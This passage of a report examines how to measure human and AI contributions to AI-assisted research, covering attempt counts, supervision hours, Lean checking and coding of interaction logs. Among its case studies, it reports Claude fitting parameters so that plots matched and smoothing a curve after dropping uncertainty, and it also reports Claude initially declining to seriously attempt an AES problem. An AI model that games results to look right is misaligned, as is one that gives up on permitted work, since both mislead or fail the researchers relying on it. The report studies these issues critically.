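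The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of the number of discoveries, since several manuscripts can depend on one argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of one sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

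OpenAI told Scientific American that it gave a single prompt to one agent for almost all of the papers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, notes two exceptions to the standard procedure, including a result about the Riemann zeta function whose text a person edited for readability. If OpenAI's description is right, people had little room to steer the work while it was under way. The size of the problem list is also evidence against much steering beforehand, because hardly anyone could write tailored hints for 4,000 problems. A large number of attempts therefore lowers the estimate of the AI's reliability, but also of how much people helped with each success.

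"A single prompt" doesn't specify how many times the agent ran on it. If OpenAI ran every prompt once, 9.3 per cent is the average pass@1. If it ran every prompt ten times and kept the best answer, 9.3 per cent is the average pass@10, and the chance of success on any one run is lower. The total of 4,000 also doesn't show which problems the model failed on, and a specialist would need the failures in number theory to judge whether the model is good at it.

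The prompts would help determine how much guidance the model received, but OpenAI published them for only ten of the proofs. For the same ten, it published summaries of the model's attempts, which it calls reasoning traces. Leech and colleagues reject that label. A week earlier, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice. It reported computing use as an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. If the problems without results took as long, the model used about 32 hours for each problem solved or advanced.

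It is also unclear how much of the selection was automatic. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the rest, a person or a model must have judged the argument good enough to post. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal version could have problems.

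In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that outsiders know nothing about the failure rate or the procedure, including whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly. The count of 4,000 partly addresses the failure rate, but the procedure is still unknown. This matters here because if a model revises its own proof against Lean a thousand times, what OpenAI counts as one attempt includes a great deal of automatic selection.

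### Three papers for a workshop

Outside mathematics, there is often no checker to select among attempts. The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic collaborators, proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop on negative and unexpected results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their own paper, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), describes all three as fully autonomous. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones.

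The team gave the system the workshop's theme and got about twenty ideas. It then changed the instructions to ask for real-world applications and got about twenty more. People chose three of the roughly forty, looking for ideas that suited the theme and might interest readers. The system carried out each chosen idea several times from different random starting points and wrote a full paper each time. People read these papers and submitted the best one for each idea.

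One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. Reviewers rejected the other two. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand. The paper reported that an idea for helping neural networks to generalise hadn't worked. When the team inspected the code, it found an error the reviewers had missed: about 57 per cent of the test data overlapped with the training data.

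Yamada and colleagues argue that none of this selection counts as human involvement in the science, because nobody edited the ideas, the code or the text. They compare it to a professor deciding which of many students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is apt, but it supports the opposite conclusion, because deciding which work is good enough is a large part of what a professor contributes to a research group. The team also says it could have avoided the last choice by submitting every paper. That would have replaced its own judgement with the reviewers', so people would still have done the selecting.

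The team says it wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it could. One acceptance in three submissions is consistent with an acceptance rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent, and people had already picked those three from a larger number of papers. If the system wrote five papers for each idea, the result would be one acceptance from 15 papers. The standard was also fairly low, because workshops of this kind typically accept 60 to 80 per cent of submissions. The experiment still shows that in early 2025 an AI could write a paper that passed review at this level, provided people chose the idea and the draft.

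### Fixing the denominator in advance

Surveys of published successes don't show how many attempts failed. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects claims that AI has settled open problems, and 14 of the 50 entries in one of its tables concern Erdős problems. AI may be good at these problems, or people may just keep trying them because the list is convenient. The survey presents its results as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a count of problems that AI has solved.

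A fixed list of problems prevents a company from quietly dropping the ones its model can't solve. Someone still has to choose the list, ideally someone with no stake in the outcome. Mathematicians have tried to solve FrontierMath's open problems, whereas a problem marked "open" in the Erdős database may not have been attempted. But FrontierMath's open problems must have answers that a program can check, which excludes much of mathematics. Fixed lists also become less useful over time, because published solutions contaminate later tests.

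Registering the plan in advance covers the choices that a list leaves open. Medical researchers publish a clinical trial's plan before it starts so that they can't change the measure of success after seeing the data. Mara could do the same by posting a dated page before her overnight run. She would name the twelve questions and the model, limit herself to one attempt at each question and up to five more on any that looked promising, and commit to counting only the proofs that Lean accepted. She would then have to report one success in twelve questions, and readers would know that she had picked the promising one.

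Registration is easy to cheat on with a private model. A company can try 4,000 problems in secret, then register the 372 it has already solved. It can't do this if an outside body withholds the problems until the day of the test and runs the systems itself, as First Proof's organisers did in their later rounds. The mathematicians' advisory group went further and asked companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. It said it worried that the companies would get ahead of everyone else, but using a public model would also let other people repeat the attempts and estimate the failure rate.

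Publishing every output gives readers the most information. OpenAI did this for the first round of First Proof, posting all ten of its proof attempts, including the one it had wrongly believed to be correct. Outsiders can then look for good answers the company missed and bad ones it approved. People can read ten attempts, but hardly anyone would read the failures from 4,000 problems, and the expert hours spent reading them should also count as part of the effort behind a success. A sensible compromise would be to publish everything in a searchable archive and have experts grade a random sample. If they graded 200 of the roughly 3,600 outputs that OpenAI left out in October and found no correct proof, the share of overlooked successes would very probably be below 1.5 per cent, or about 54 proofs.

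## Counting the human hours of supervision and checking

Every part of supervising an AI takes an expert's time, including reading failed proofs. To find out how much human time her theorem took, Mara could keep a ledger of the hours she spent on each kind of work. As in METR's fixed-task trial, she would count only active human time, which excludes the six hours the agent ran while she slept.

| Kind of work | Cable question | Other eleven questions |
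| --- | --- | --- |
| Posing the question and writing the first prompt | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Later prompts | 1 | 0 |
| Reading intermediate work | 2 | 0 |
| Rejecting failures | 3 | 10 |
| Verifying the final proof | 8 | 0 |
| Rewriting the paper | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 15 |

The cable question still comes to 20 hours. The other eleven come to 15, not the 10 she counted earlier, because she also had to write their prompts. If she counts all 35 hours toward the one theorem she got, her uplift in working hours drops from about 13 to about 11. She spent more than a third of the 35 hours rejecting failed proofs, which readers of her paper won't see.

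### Charging the failures to the successes

Suppose an agent writes 100 proofs, Mara reads each for half an hour, and two are correct. She spends 50 hours reading, which is 25 hours for each correct proof. In general, if each output takes r hours to read and a fraction p of outputs are correct, the reader spends r/p hours per correct result.

Whether 25 hours is a lot depends on how long Mara would take to prove the theorem by hand. If she would take T hours, the agent saves her time only when its success rate p is greater than r/T. That means p must exceed 0.125 per cent for a theorem that would take her 400 hours, and 5 per cent for a lemma that would take her 10 hours.

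Reading times vary, because a wrong proof may have an obvious gap on its first page while a correct one needs checking to the end. If Mara needs ten minutes to reject each wrong proof and four hours to confirm each correct one, she spends about 12 hours per correct proof. Using a second model as a filter saves more time. The filter in the earlier example would leave her about seven proofs to read, which at half an hour each is less than two hours per correct proof. But a filter may reject correct proofs, and she can only find out how many by reading some of those it rejected.

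### What counts as an hour

A computer log records when Mara sent each message but not what she did in between. If she sent one at 2:00 and the next at 2:40, she may have spent the time checking the agent's argument or eating lunch. One way to estimate her working time is to add up the gaps between events in the log, counting no gap as longer than a fixed limit. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026), a case study of one investigator's system, reports 579.7 active hours with a limit of 30 minutes and 674.1 with a limit of 60. Doubling the limit therefore raises the total by 16 per cent. Both totals cover activity in the whole system, so the investigator's own hours could be far fewer.

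*From Paper to Program* (Zhou, 2026) reports total elapsed time and active working time separately. Zhou, a physicist, supervised AI models that turned published methods for simulating quantum systems into working programs. The first program took less than 24 hours from start to finish, including about 14 hours of active collaboration. Zhou also counted rounds of feedback, which ranged from 0 to 13 in the 16 runs that used a detailed technical specification of the same method. A round could be a pasted error message or a remark that a physical quantity looked wrong, so two runs with the same count could have needed very different amounts of thought.

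Hours are harder to assign when one person supervises several agents. If a researcher watches four projects during an eight-hour day and records eight hours for each, the records add up to 32 hours. Dividing the day equally gives each project two hours, even if one of them took nearly all the researcher's attention. METR considers its own time records unreliable for programmers who ran several agents at once. The eight-hour total for the day is still correct, so hours are more reliable for a group's whole output than for any single result.

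According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and more researchers were running four or more agents at once. That ratio compares running time with working time, so it does not measure how much of the research the agents did. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

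The time people spend building the system also counts. If a harness takes 200 hours to build, that adds 200 hours to the count for a single theorem, but only 12 minutes per theorem if it produces a thousand. Zhou's specifications, which AI models wrote and revised, could also be used for more than one run. For the first method, all 16 pairings of a specification with a programming model succeeded, compared with 6 of 13 attempts made directly from the published article. A ledger should therefore list building time separately, along with the number of results that share it.

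An expert's hour can achieve much more than a novice's. Weinhold worked with several AI systems on a formal proof in economics without the technical skills it required. One of the systems proposed the right approach on the first day, but the collaboration dropped it as too ambitious and found a simpler version only after long trial and error. An expert might have recognised the idea at once, and the count of human hours would then have been lower even though the human's judgement had contributed more. Recording who did the work and what they already knew makes the hours easier to interpret.

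### Tracking time and defects

Few people would fill in a ledger by hand every day. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. Some categories cover ordinary research, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers. Others cover work with AI, such as prompting it, reviewing its output and debugging its behaviour. A company would report the mean and median share of time in each category and track both over time. If researchers moved from writing code to reviewing AI-written code, that would be strong evidence that AI was doing more of the work.

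The software would miss an idea that Mara had on a walk. It also couldn't easily distinguish an hour of careful checking from an hour when she had the same file open but was thinking about something else. Chan and colleagues add that people may spend less time on a task but put more mental effort into reviewing the AI's work, that a company's changing priorities can shift how people use their time, and that employees may worry about privacy.

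They also propose measuring how often AI outputs turn out to have defects at each level of oversight. A company would sample code changes, data analyses or records of how AI monitored a training run. For each one, it would note what kind of human review it received, whether AI helped with the review, how serious any defects were and when they were found.

Combining the two measures would show how much review time it takes to prevent a defect. Suppose a five-minute review leaves a defect in 8 per cent of code changes and an hour's review leaves one in 2 per cent. Giving 1,000 changes the longer review would take about 917 extra hours and prevent 60 defects, or about 15 hours per defect. A company could then decide whether a typical defect costs it more than 15 hours of a reviewer's pay.

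The calculation works only if similar changes receive each level of review. Companies will probably review the riskiest code most carefully, so carefully reviewed code could have more defects than code nobody read. Assigning the level of review at random would make the groups comparable. Chan and colleagues also warn that "review" could mean anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit, and that people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper.

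### Projects with recorded hours

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results that each cost about $100,000 in model use but needed very different amounts of checking. One is an attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages designed to withstand quantum computers. A researcher worked with the model Claude Mythos Preview for a week, and finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematics behind HAWK, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

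People could check this attack by running it and seeing whether it recovered the key. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, reports that the code can break a weakened version of HAWK, used as a public challenge, in only a few hours. Anthropic does not say how much of the week the researcher spent actively working, so the 60 hours should not be read as human hours.

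The other result is an attack on AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data, weakened to 7 of its usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack requires about 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can run it. Claude found the main idea in three days, during which the researcher sent it three short messages of encouragement. It then refined the idea over a few more days. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. In all, Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the method and preparing the paper. Specialists could probably have checked it faster.

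In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz gives a more detailed account of his own time. (He is not the Richard Schwartz who posed the First Proof question about the square root of 3.) In December 2025 he guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the debris from particle collisions. He allowed himself only text prompts, and could not edit files or paste in his own calculations.

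Schwartz's project took two weeks, 270 sessions, 110 drafts and 50 to 60 hours of his time. He also lists 51,248 messages, which over 60 hours is about one every four seconds. He can't have read most of them carefully, so the number of messages is a poor substitute for hours.

Claude had a 20-page draft after three days. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match. In a later plot, it had dropped part of the uncertainty and smoothed the curve to make it look better. Getting the results right took about another week, so a count of hours that stopped at the first draft would have left out most of the work. Schwartz also had models from OpenAI and Google check Claude's calculations, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

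Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI, and that Claude made his research ten times as fast. Three to five months is about 6.5 to 11 times as long as two weeks, so the two estimates are consistent, but the speedup depends on the same kind of guess as Mara's 400 hours.

In another physics project, reported by Harvard Gazette (2026), an internal OpenAI model proved a formula in 12 hours. Andrew Strominger and three other physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper, which is about 160 human hours if all four worked full time.

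| Result | Time for the AI or the project | Human time | How people checked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK attack | 60 hours to find, develop and verify | One researcher, over a week | Ran the attack |
| Weakened AES attack | About a week of AI work | Several hundred hours, including writing | Studied the argument |
| Schwartz's paper | Two weeks in all | 50–60 hours | Checked each step, with help from other models |
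| Strominger's paper | 12 hours for the proof | Four people, one week, including writing | Recalculated by hand |
| Zhou's first program | Under 24 hours in all | About 14 hours | Compared results with known physics |

These projects differ too much for their ratios of AI time to human time to mean much. But where people had to follow a long argument themselves, checking took far more of their time than prompting.

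### What a proof checker saves

Suppose the 100 proofs in the earlier example are in Lean and all address the same formal statement. Lean rejects the 98 wrong ones, and Mara has to read only the statement. If that takes her an hour, she spends half an hour per correct proof instead of 25 hours.

The ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 filled 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Someone who trusts Lean can read the formal statements instead. Until recently, this saving was rarely worth the work of putting a proof into Lean. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, cites an older estimate of 40 hours per textbook page. At that rate, formalising the ten results would have taken one person about five years. AI now does most of this work, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician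 with a subscription to a leading model can follow.

A formal statement is short but easy to misread. For natural numbers in Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, which could change the meaning of a theorem about lost cables without anyone noticing. A statement might also assume a combination of properties that no network has, in which case Lean would accept a correct proof but the theorem would apply to nothing. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of such mismatches specification risk and make it the human's responsibility. Mara could reduce it by having Lean apply the theorem to a small network she has already worked out by hand.

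The risk grows when the AI writes the statement as well as the proof, because a wrong statement may be easier to prove than the right one. Wrong statements would then be overrepresented among those with proofs that Lean accepts. It is safer for a person to approve the statement before the AI starts. *Updates* (2026) describes a set-up that keeps theorem statements in a separate folder, where people can review them, and uses two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check the finished proofs against those statements.

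OpenAI's October release suggests how often this reading matters. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

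Lean can save an enormous amount of checking time when its library already contains a statement of the theorem. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had made with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At half an hour a page, one person would need about 60 working years to read them. The Lean community confirmed the proof in a day because Lean's mathematical library already contained a statement of the hypothesis. Lean did not remove the time spent on steering, since Alpöge had guided Claude for months.

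Lean can also confirm a theorem without confirming the argument in the accompanying paper. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports that OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours while working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Nobody could review all of those messages, but 17 hours later the agents had a Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the Lean proof with the written one and finds that the two do not correspond. It also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. A person can still check one short statement carefully, but anyone who wants to rely on the written argument has to read it.

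Some mathematicians would want to read a proof even after Lean has accepted it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman argues that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority, and that he doesn't know it is true until he has studied it himself. That is a demanding standard, since mathematicians regularly use theorems whose proofs they have never read. But somebody has to understand a proof before people can use its ideas elsewhere, and the ledger should list the time spent on understanding separately from verification.

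### Short remarks and long hours

One objection to counting hours is that they measure how long a contribution took, not how much it mattered. Mara's decisive advice was two sentences long. The central formula in Schwartz's paper was wrong until he sent Claude a short instruction that began "Your collinear sector is wrong". He also spent time asking for changes to font sizes and labels, which added nothing to the physics.

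Short remarks often have hours of work behind them. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that the formula was the problem, and those hours belong in a ledger that includes reading and checking. Other remarks take only a minute but draw on years of training, which no project's ledger includes. In *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), Nguyen describes supervising an agent for 12 working days while it built software to predict how galaxies cluster. The agent spent 33 of its 57 sessions making adjustments within an unsuitable design, and kept the design even when asked to reconsider. It changed course only after Nguyen introduced a specific concept from physics.

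A remark with no technical content can still matter. At first Claude would not seriously attempt the AES problem, saying that nobody could improve on the known attacks. The researcher told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own harness to search for new ideas and began to find some.

The best reply to the objection is to accept it and use hours only to measure how much of people's limited attention a result took, and therefore how many more results the same people could handle. If every new attack took two researchers a month to check, the pair could confirm about twelve a year, however many Claude found. To learn whether a particular remark mattered, Mara should record what was said along with the minute it took, then run the agent again without the remark.

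## Reading the logs of work between people and AI

The software logs Mara's prompts, the model's replies and the agent's actions, so she doesn't have to write down each remark as she makes it. People produce these logs during ordinary work, so collecting them takes less effort than running a randomised trial. A log can show who introduced an idea and who caught a mistake, but not what would have happened if someone had left a message out.

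### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, classifies logs in bulk. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from one week in February, from both the company's chat service, Claude.ai, and its API, through which other programs send requests to a model. The company has since begun sampling a portion of conversations every day, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026).

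Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it. No employee reads the conversations. The system counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups similar answers to open-ended questions into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and that researchers see only the descriptions and totals. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from data it was about to release. They identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

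One question is how the person and Claude worked together. Claude answers by choosing among five patterns, which the Index groups into automation (handing over a whole task) and augmentation (working on it together).

| Pattern | An example from Mara's work | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | She asks for a proof to be translated into Lean | Automation |
| Feedback loop | She pastes error messages back until a program runs | Automation |
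| Task iteration | She and Claude revise an introduction together | Augmentation |
| Validation | She asks Claude to check a proof she has written | Augmentation |
| Learning | She asks Claude to explain a theorem | Augmentation |

In February 2026, 53 per cent of Claude.ai conversations were augmentation and 44 per cent were automation, compared with 52 and 45 per cent in November 2025, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). Across five samples since January 2025, automation exceeded augmentation only in August 2025. The small shift since November doesn't show that anyone changed how they work, because over the same three months coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations and more casual users signed up.

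Delegation is more common when programs call Claude through the API. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business use through the API was automation, compared with about 50 per cent on Claude.ai. The API share had fallen sharply by February, but it is hard to compare with the share for chat. By then, much of the API traffic came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which splits a job into many small calls that each get their own label. An afternoon's work might count as one conversation in chat but as many separate tasks in the API. Coding work was also moving from chat to the API, so delegation could have increased overall even though the share on Claude.ai held steady.

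How much people steer Claude depends heavily on the product they use, even when the output is the same. Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. (The chat figures include Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks.) Claude Code sessions also scored 0.37 points higher than chats, on average, on a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used the Sonnet models, so better models explain only part of it.

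### Ideas that the classes miss

Suppose Mara types a page that sets out the cable question, warns about bottlenecks and tells the agent to count cuts. The agent returns a correct proof and she doesn't reply. That conversation is directive, so it counts as automation, although the decisive idea was hers. If she had given the agent that idea only after a first proof failed, the conversation might well have counted as task iteration, and so as augmentation.

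Even that isn't certain. One of Anthropic's examples of a feedback loop is a person who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Mara's advice about cuts is also a follow-up request, so a model could reasonably put it in either class. An idea that rescues a proof could therefore get the same label as a request to change an email's tone.

A long stretch of unattended work can be a sign of human expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A novice's prompt typically led to about 5 actions by Claude and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Part of this link may come from how Anthropic measured expertise, since Claude rated it partly by how precisely people framed their directions. But a precise request would plausibly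 also leave the agent less to ask about.

Logs also leave out whatever happened before they began. Mara might have got the idea of counting cuts from a colleague or from another company's model. Either way, this log would show only that she typed it.

### Who makes which decisions

A more detailed approach classifies the decisions in a conversation. In the same study of Claude Code, a model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

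The percentages show this division, which a single label would have hidden, but every decision counts equally toward them. Choosing to count cuts and choosing to stop after three lemmas would each be one planning decision. The model can also attribute a decision only to whoever expressed it. If Claude offers three approaches and Mara picks one, the planning decision is attributed to Mara, although she chose from Claude's ideas.

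Researchers at Stanford used Anthropic's system to study roughly 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. They found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of them while Claude assisted, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). This is compatible with the Index classing 44 per cent of conversations as automation, because a person can direct a task and then hand it over. If both figures held for the same conversations, people would have set the direction in at least about four in ten of the automated ones, though this is only a rough guide because the samples come from different months.

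In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) classified over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. This evidence is useful because it separates two stages that a report might group together as "ideation", even though the AI's part in them differs.

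After about a third of their requests, scientists followed up on the AI's output, for example by asking it to clarify, check or revise something. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. They may also have checked the output from the other two thirds, since someone who redoes a derivation on paper and finds it correct has no reason to write back.

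The number of messages or sessions spent on an activity is also a poor guide to its importance to the result. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of the sessions in Claude and 48.1 per cent of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). But the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance to their results.

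### Coding a log message by message

For a single result, a coder can read the whole log and give each human message one of four codes. An idea adds content, such as a question, an approach or an example. A correction identifies an error. A procedure tells the agent how to work without adding content, and an approval accepts the work or tells the agent to continue. If a message does two of these, the coder splits it.

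The coder then works backwards from the finished result. For each lemma in a proof, they find where it first appeared in the log and which human messages it drew on. Kim and colleagues trace goals back through conversations in a similar way, but here the coder traces the steps of an argument.

Suppose Mara and the agent have settled her other question, about how fast a message can spread through a network. The log contains eight messages from her.

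| | Mara's message | Code | Does the final proof depend on it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Poses the question and gives definitions | Idea | Yes, it determines the theorem |
| 2 | Suggests starting with networks that have no loops | Idea | No, the agent dropped this approach |
| 3 | Tells the agent to test its guesses on small networks | Procedure | Yes, a test revealed the pattern behind lemma 1 |
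| 4 | Tells the agent to carry on | Approval | Apparently not |
| 5 | Points out that lemma 2 fails if two copies of the message need the same cable | Correction | Yes, the agent added a condition |
| 6 | Suggests grouping computers by distance from the sender | Idea | Yes, lemma 3 uses the groups |
| 7 | Asks for a shorter write-up | Procedure | No, only the wording changed |
| 8 | Accepts the proof | Approval | No |

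Counting the codes alone would credit Mara with three ideas. Using the trace, we would drop loop-free networks, which the agent abandoned, and add her instruction to test small cases, which looked like routine management but led to lemma 1. Mara deserves some credit for knowing that such tests often help, though the agent found the pattern.

Tracing the mathematics can miss a message that mattered. No lemma draws on message 4, but the agent may have been about to give up when Mara told it to carry on. Encouragement with no technical content did change the course of Claude's work on AES. The coder should also check what the agent was doing just before each message and whether it changed direction afterwards. Message 2 needs the same check because the agent may have learned from the failed approach that loops were the real difficulty.

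The trace shows that lemma 3 used Mara's suggestion, but not that the agent needed it. To test whether it did, she can run an ablation from just before message 6, replacing her suggestion with "carry on".

Tracing greatly reduces the number of such experiments needed. There are 128 ways to keep or remove the seven messages after the question, but only 8 ways to keep or remove the three that the proof depends on.

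### Whether two readers would agree

People may code the same message differently. "Does this still work if two copies need the same cable?" could be coded as a correction or an idea, depending on whether the reader thinks Mara already knew the answer. A careful study has two people code the messages independently and reports how often they agree.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance, especially if most messages are of one kind. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

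kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders label the same 100 messages, and each marks 50 as procedures, 20 as approvals, 20 as corrections and 10 as ideas. If they assigned these labels at random, they would agree on about 34 per cent of the messages (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²). If they agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or about 0.76, which many researchers would consider good.

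But the coders could reach that score while disagreeing about nearly every idea. Each labeled ten messages as ideas, and perhaps only two of those messages were the same. The coders would then disagree about 16 messages, even if they agreed about all the others. Ideas are rare in most logs but matter most for credit, so a study should report agreement on ideas separately.

When a model labels the logs, researchers can compare its labels with human labels, with another model's labels or with records that don't depend on anyone's judgement. Anthropic found that over 90 per cent of the sessions its classifier labelled as creating or modifying code had code changes in automatic records. That is good evidence for labels about activity, but records of changed lines can't show who thought of the change. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on the majority of sessions.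 This is weaker evidence, because a majority could be little more than half, and two models may make the same mistakes. Anthropic adds that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

In its guidance to outside researchers, Anthropic says that when it first tested the system by hand, about 3 per cent of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. It warns against citing that figure for judgements about how a model behaved, because the test covered only labels for a conversation's topic. If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when the conversation offers almost no basis for it. A question about who had the key idea should therefore allow the answer "unclear".

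A badly worded question can also produce misleading results. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question from a team at Oxford because it strongly suspected that this had happened. The outside teams had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where they could compare the labels with the text. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude, whose users do less casual and creative writing. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Mara could avoid this problem by publishing her log so that other people could code it again.

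### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Researchers can also use logs to estimate how much time AI saves, without asking anyone to work without it. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, METR calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

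METR estimated the time with AI by counting the 10-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each window only once, even if the person was using several agents. Mara's messages at 2:00 and 2:40 would count as 20 minutes of work.

To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, METR first used GPT-4o to shorten each transcript while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced software engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output. METR instructed it to exclude work the user rejected or abandoned, as well as setting up the agents.

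The best estimates of the factor for individuals ran from 2.1 to 11.6, and the range widened to about 1.5 to 13 once METR allowed for variation between days. The person with the highest factor averaged 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. That person also used Claude Code for about 11 hours on a typical active day, so a factor of 11.6, taken literally, would mean about 130 hours of an engineer's work in one day.

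METR treats the factors as soft upper bounds on how much more productive people became, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code contributions from one person, 3.5 would not have happened without AI, and these accounted for about 47 per cent of the estimated time. In the session with the highest factor, 196, the user sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated that this would take a person 785 minutes. The user seems unlikely to have spent 13 hours doing it by hand, so AI may have provided a useful comparison without saving 13 hours.

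The transcripts also cover only the part of the day when people chose to use the agent. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, which AI speeds up by a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings, which it doesn't speed up. In those 8 hours the researcher does work that would take 20 hours without AI, an overall speedup of 2.5.

GPT-5's estimates are another weak point. When METR checked them against 34 human estimates, they were usually within a factor of two or three but mostly longer, partly because people often specialise in their tasks and do them faster than a typical experienced engineer. GPT-5 also judged each transcript separately, so it could miss that a user had started a new session to redo failed work. METR asked several staff members how much time they had saved over a few days, and all their answers were below the calculated factors. METR's first randomised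 trial had shown that such answers can themselves be too high.

For research, one of the rules could push the estimate in the other direction. If Mara asks for one approach and then switches to another, the method counts no time for the approach she dropped. This makes sense for software when an engineer working alone would have known what to build. But a mathematician working alone would probably have tried some dead ends too, and leaving them out makes the estimated time without AI too short.

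Epoch AI made a similar estimate for the engineers behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and also considers it an upper bound. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently, so the time needed to reproduce exactly what they made overstates the time they saved.

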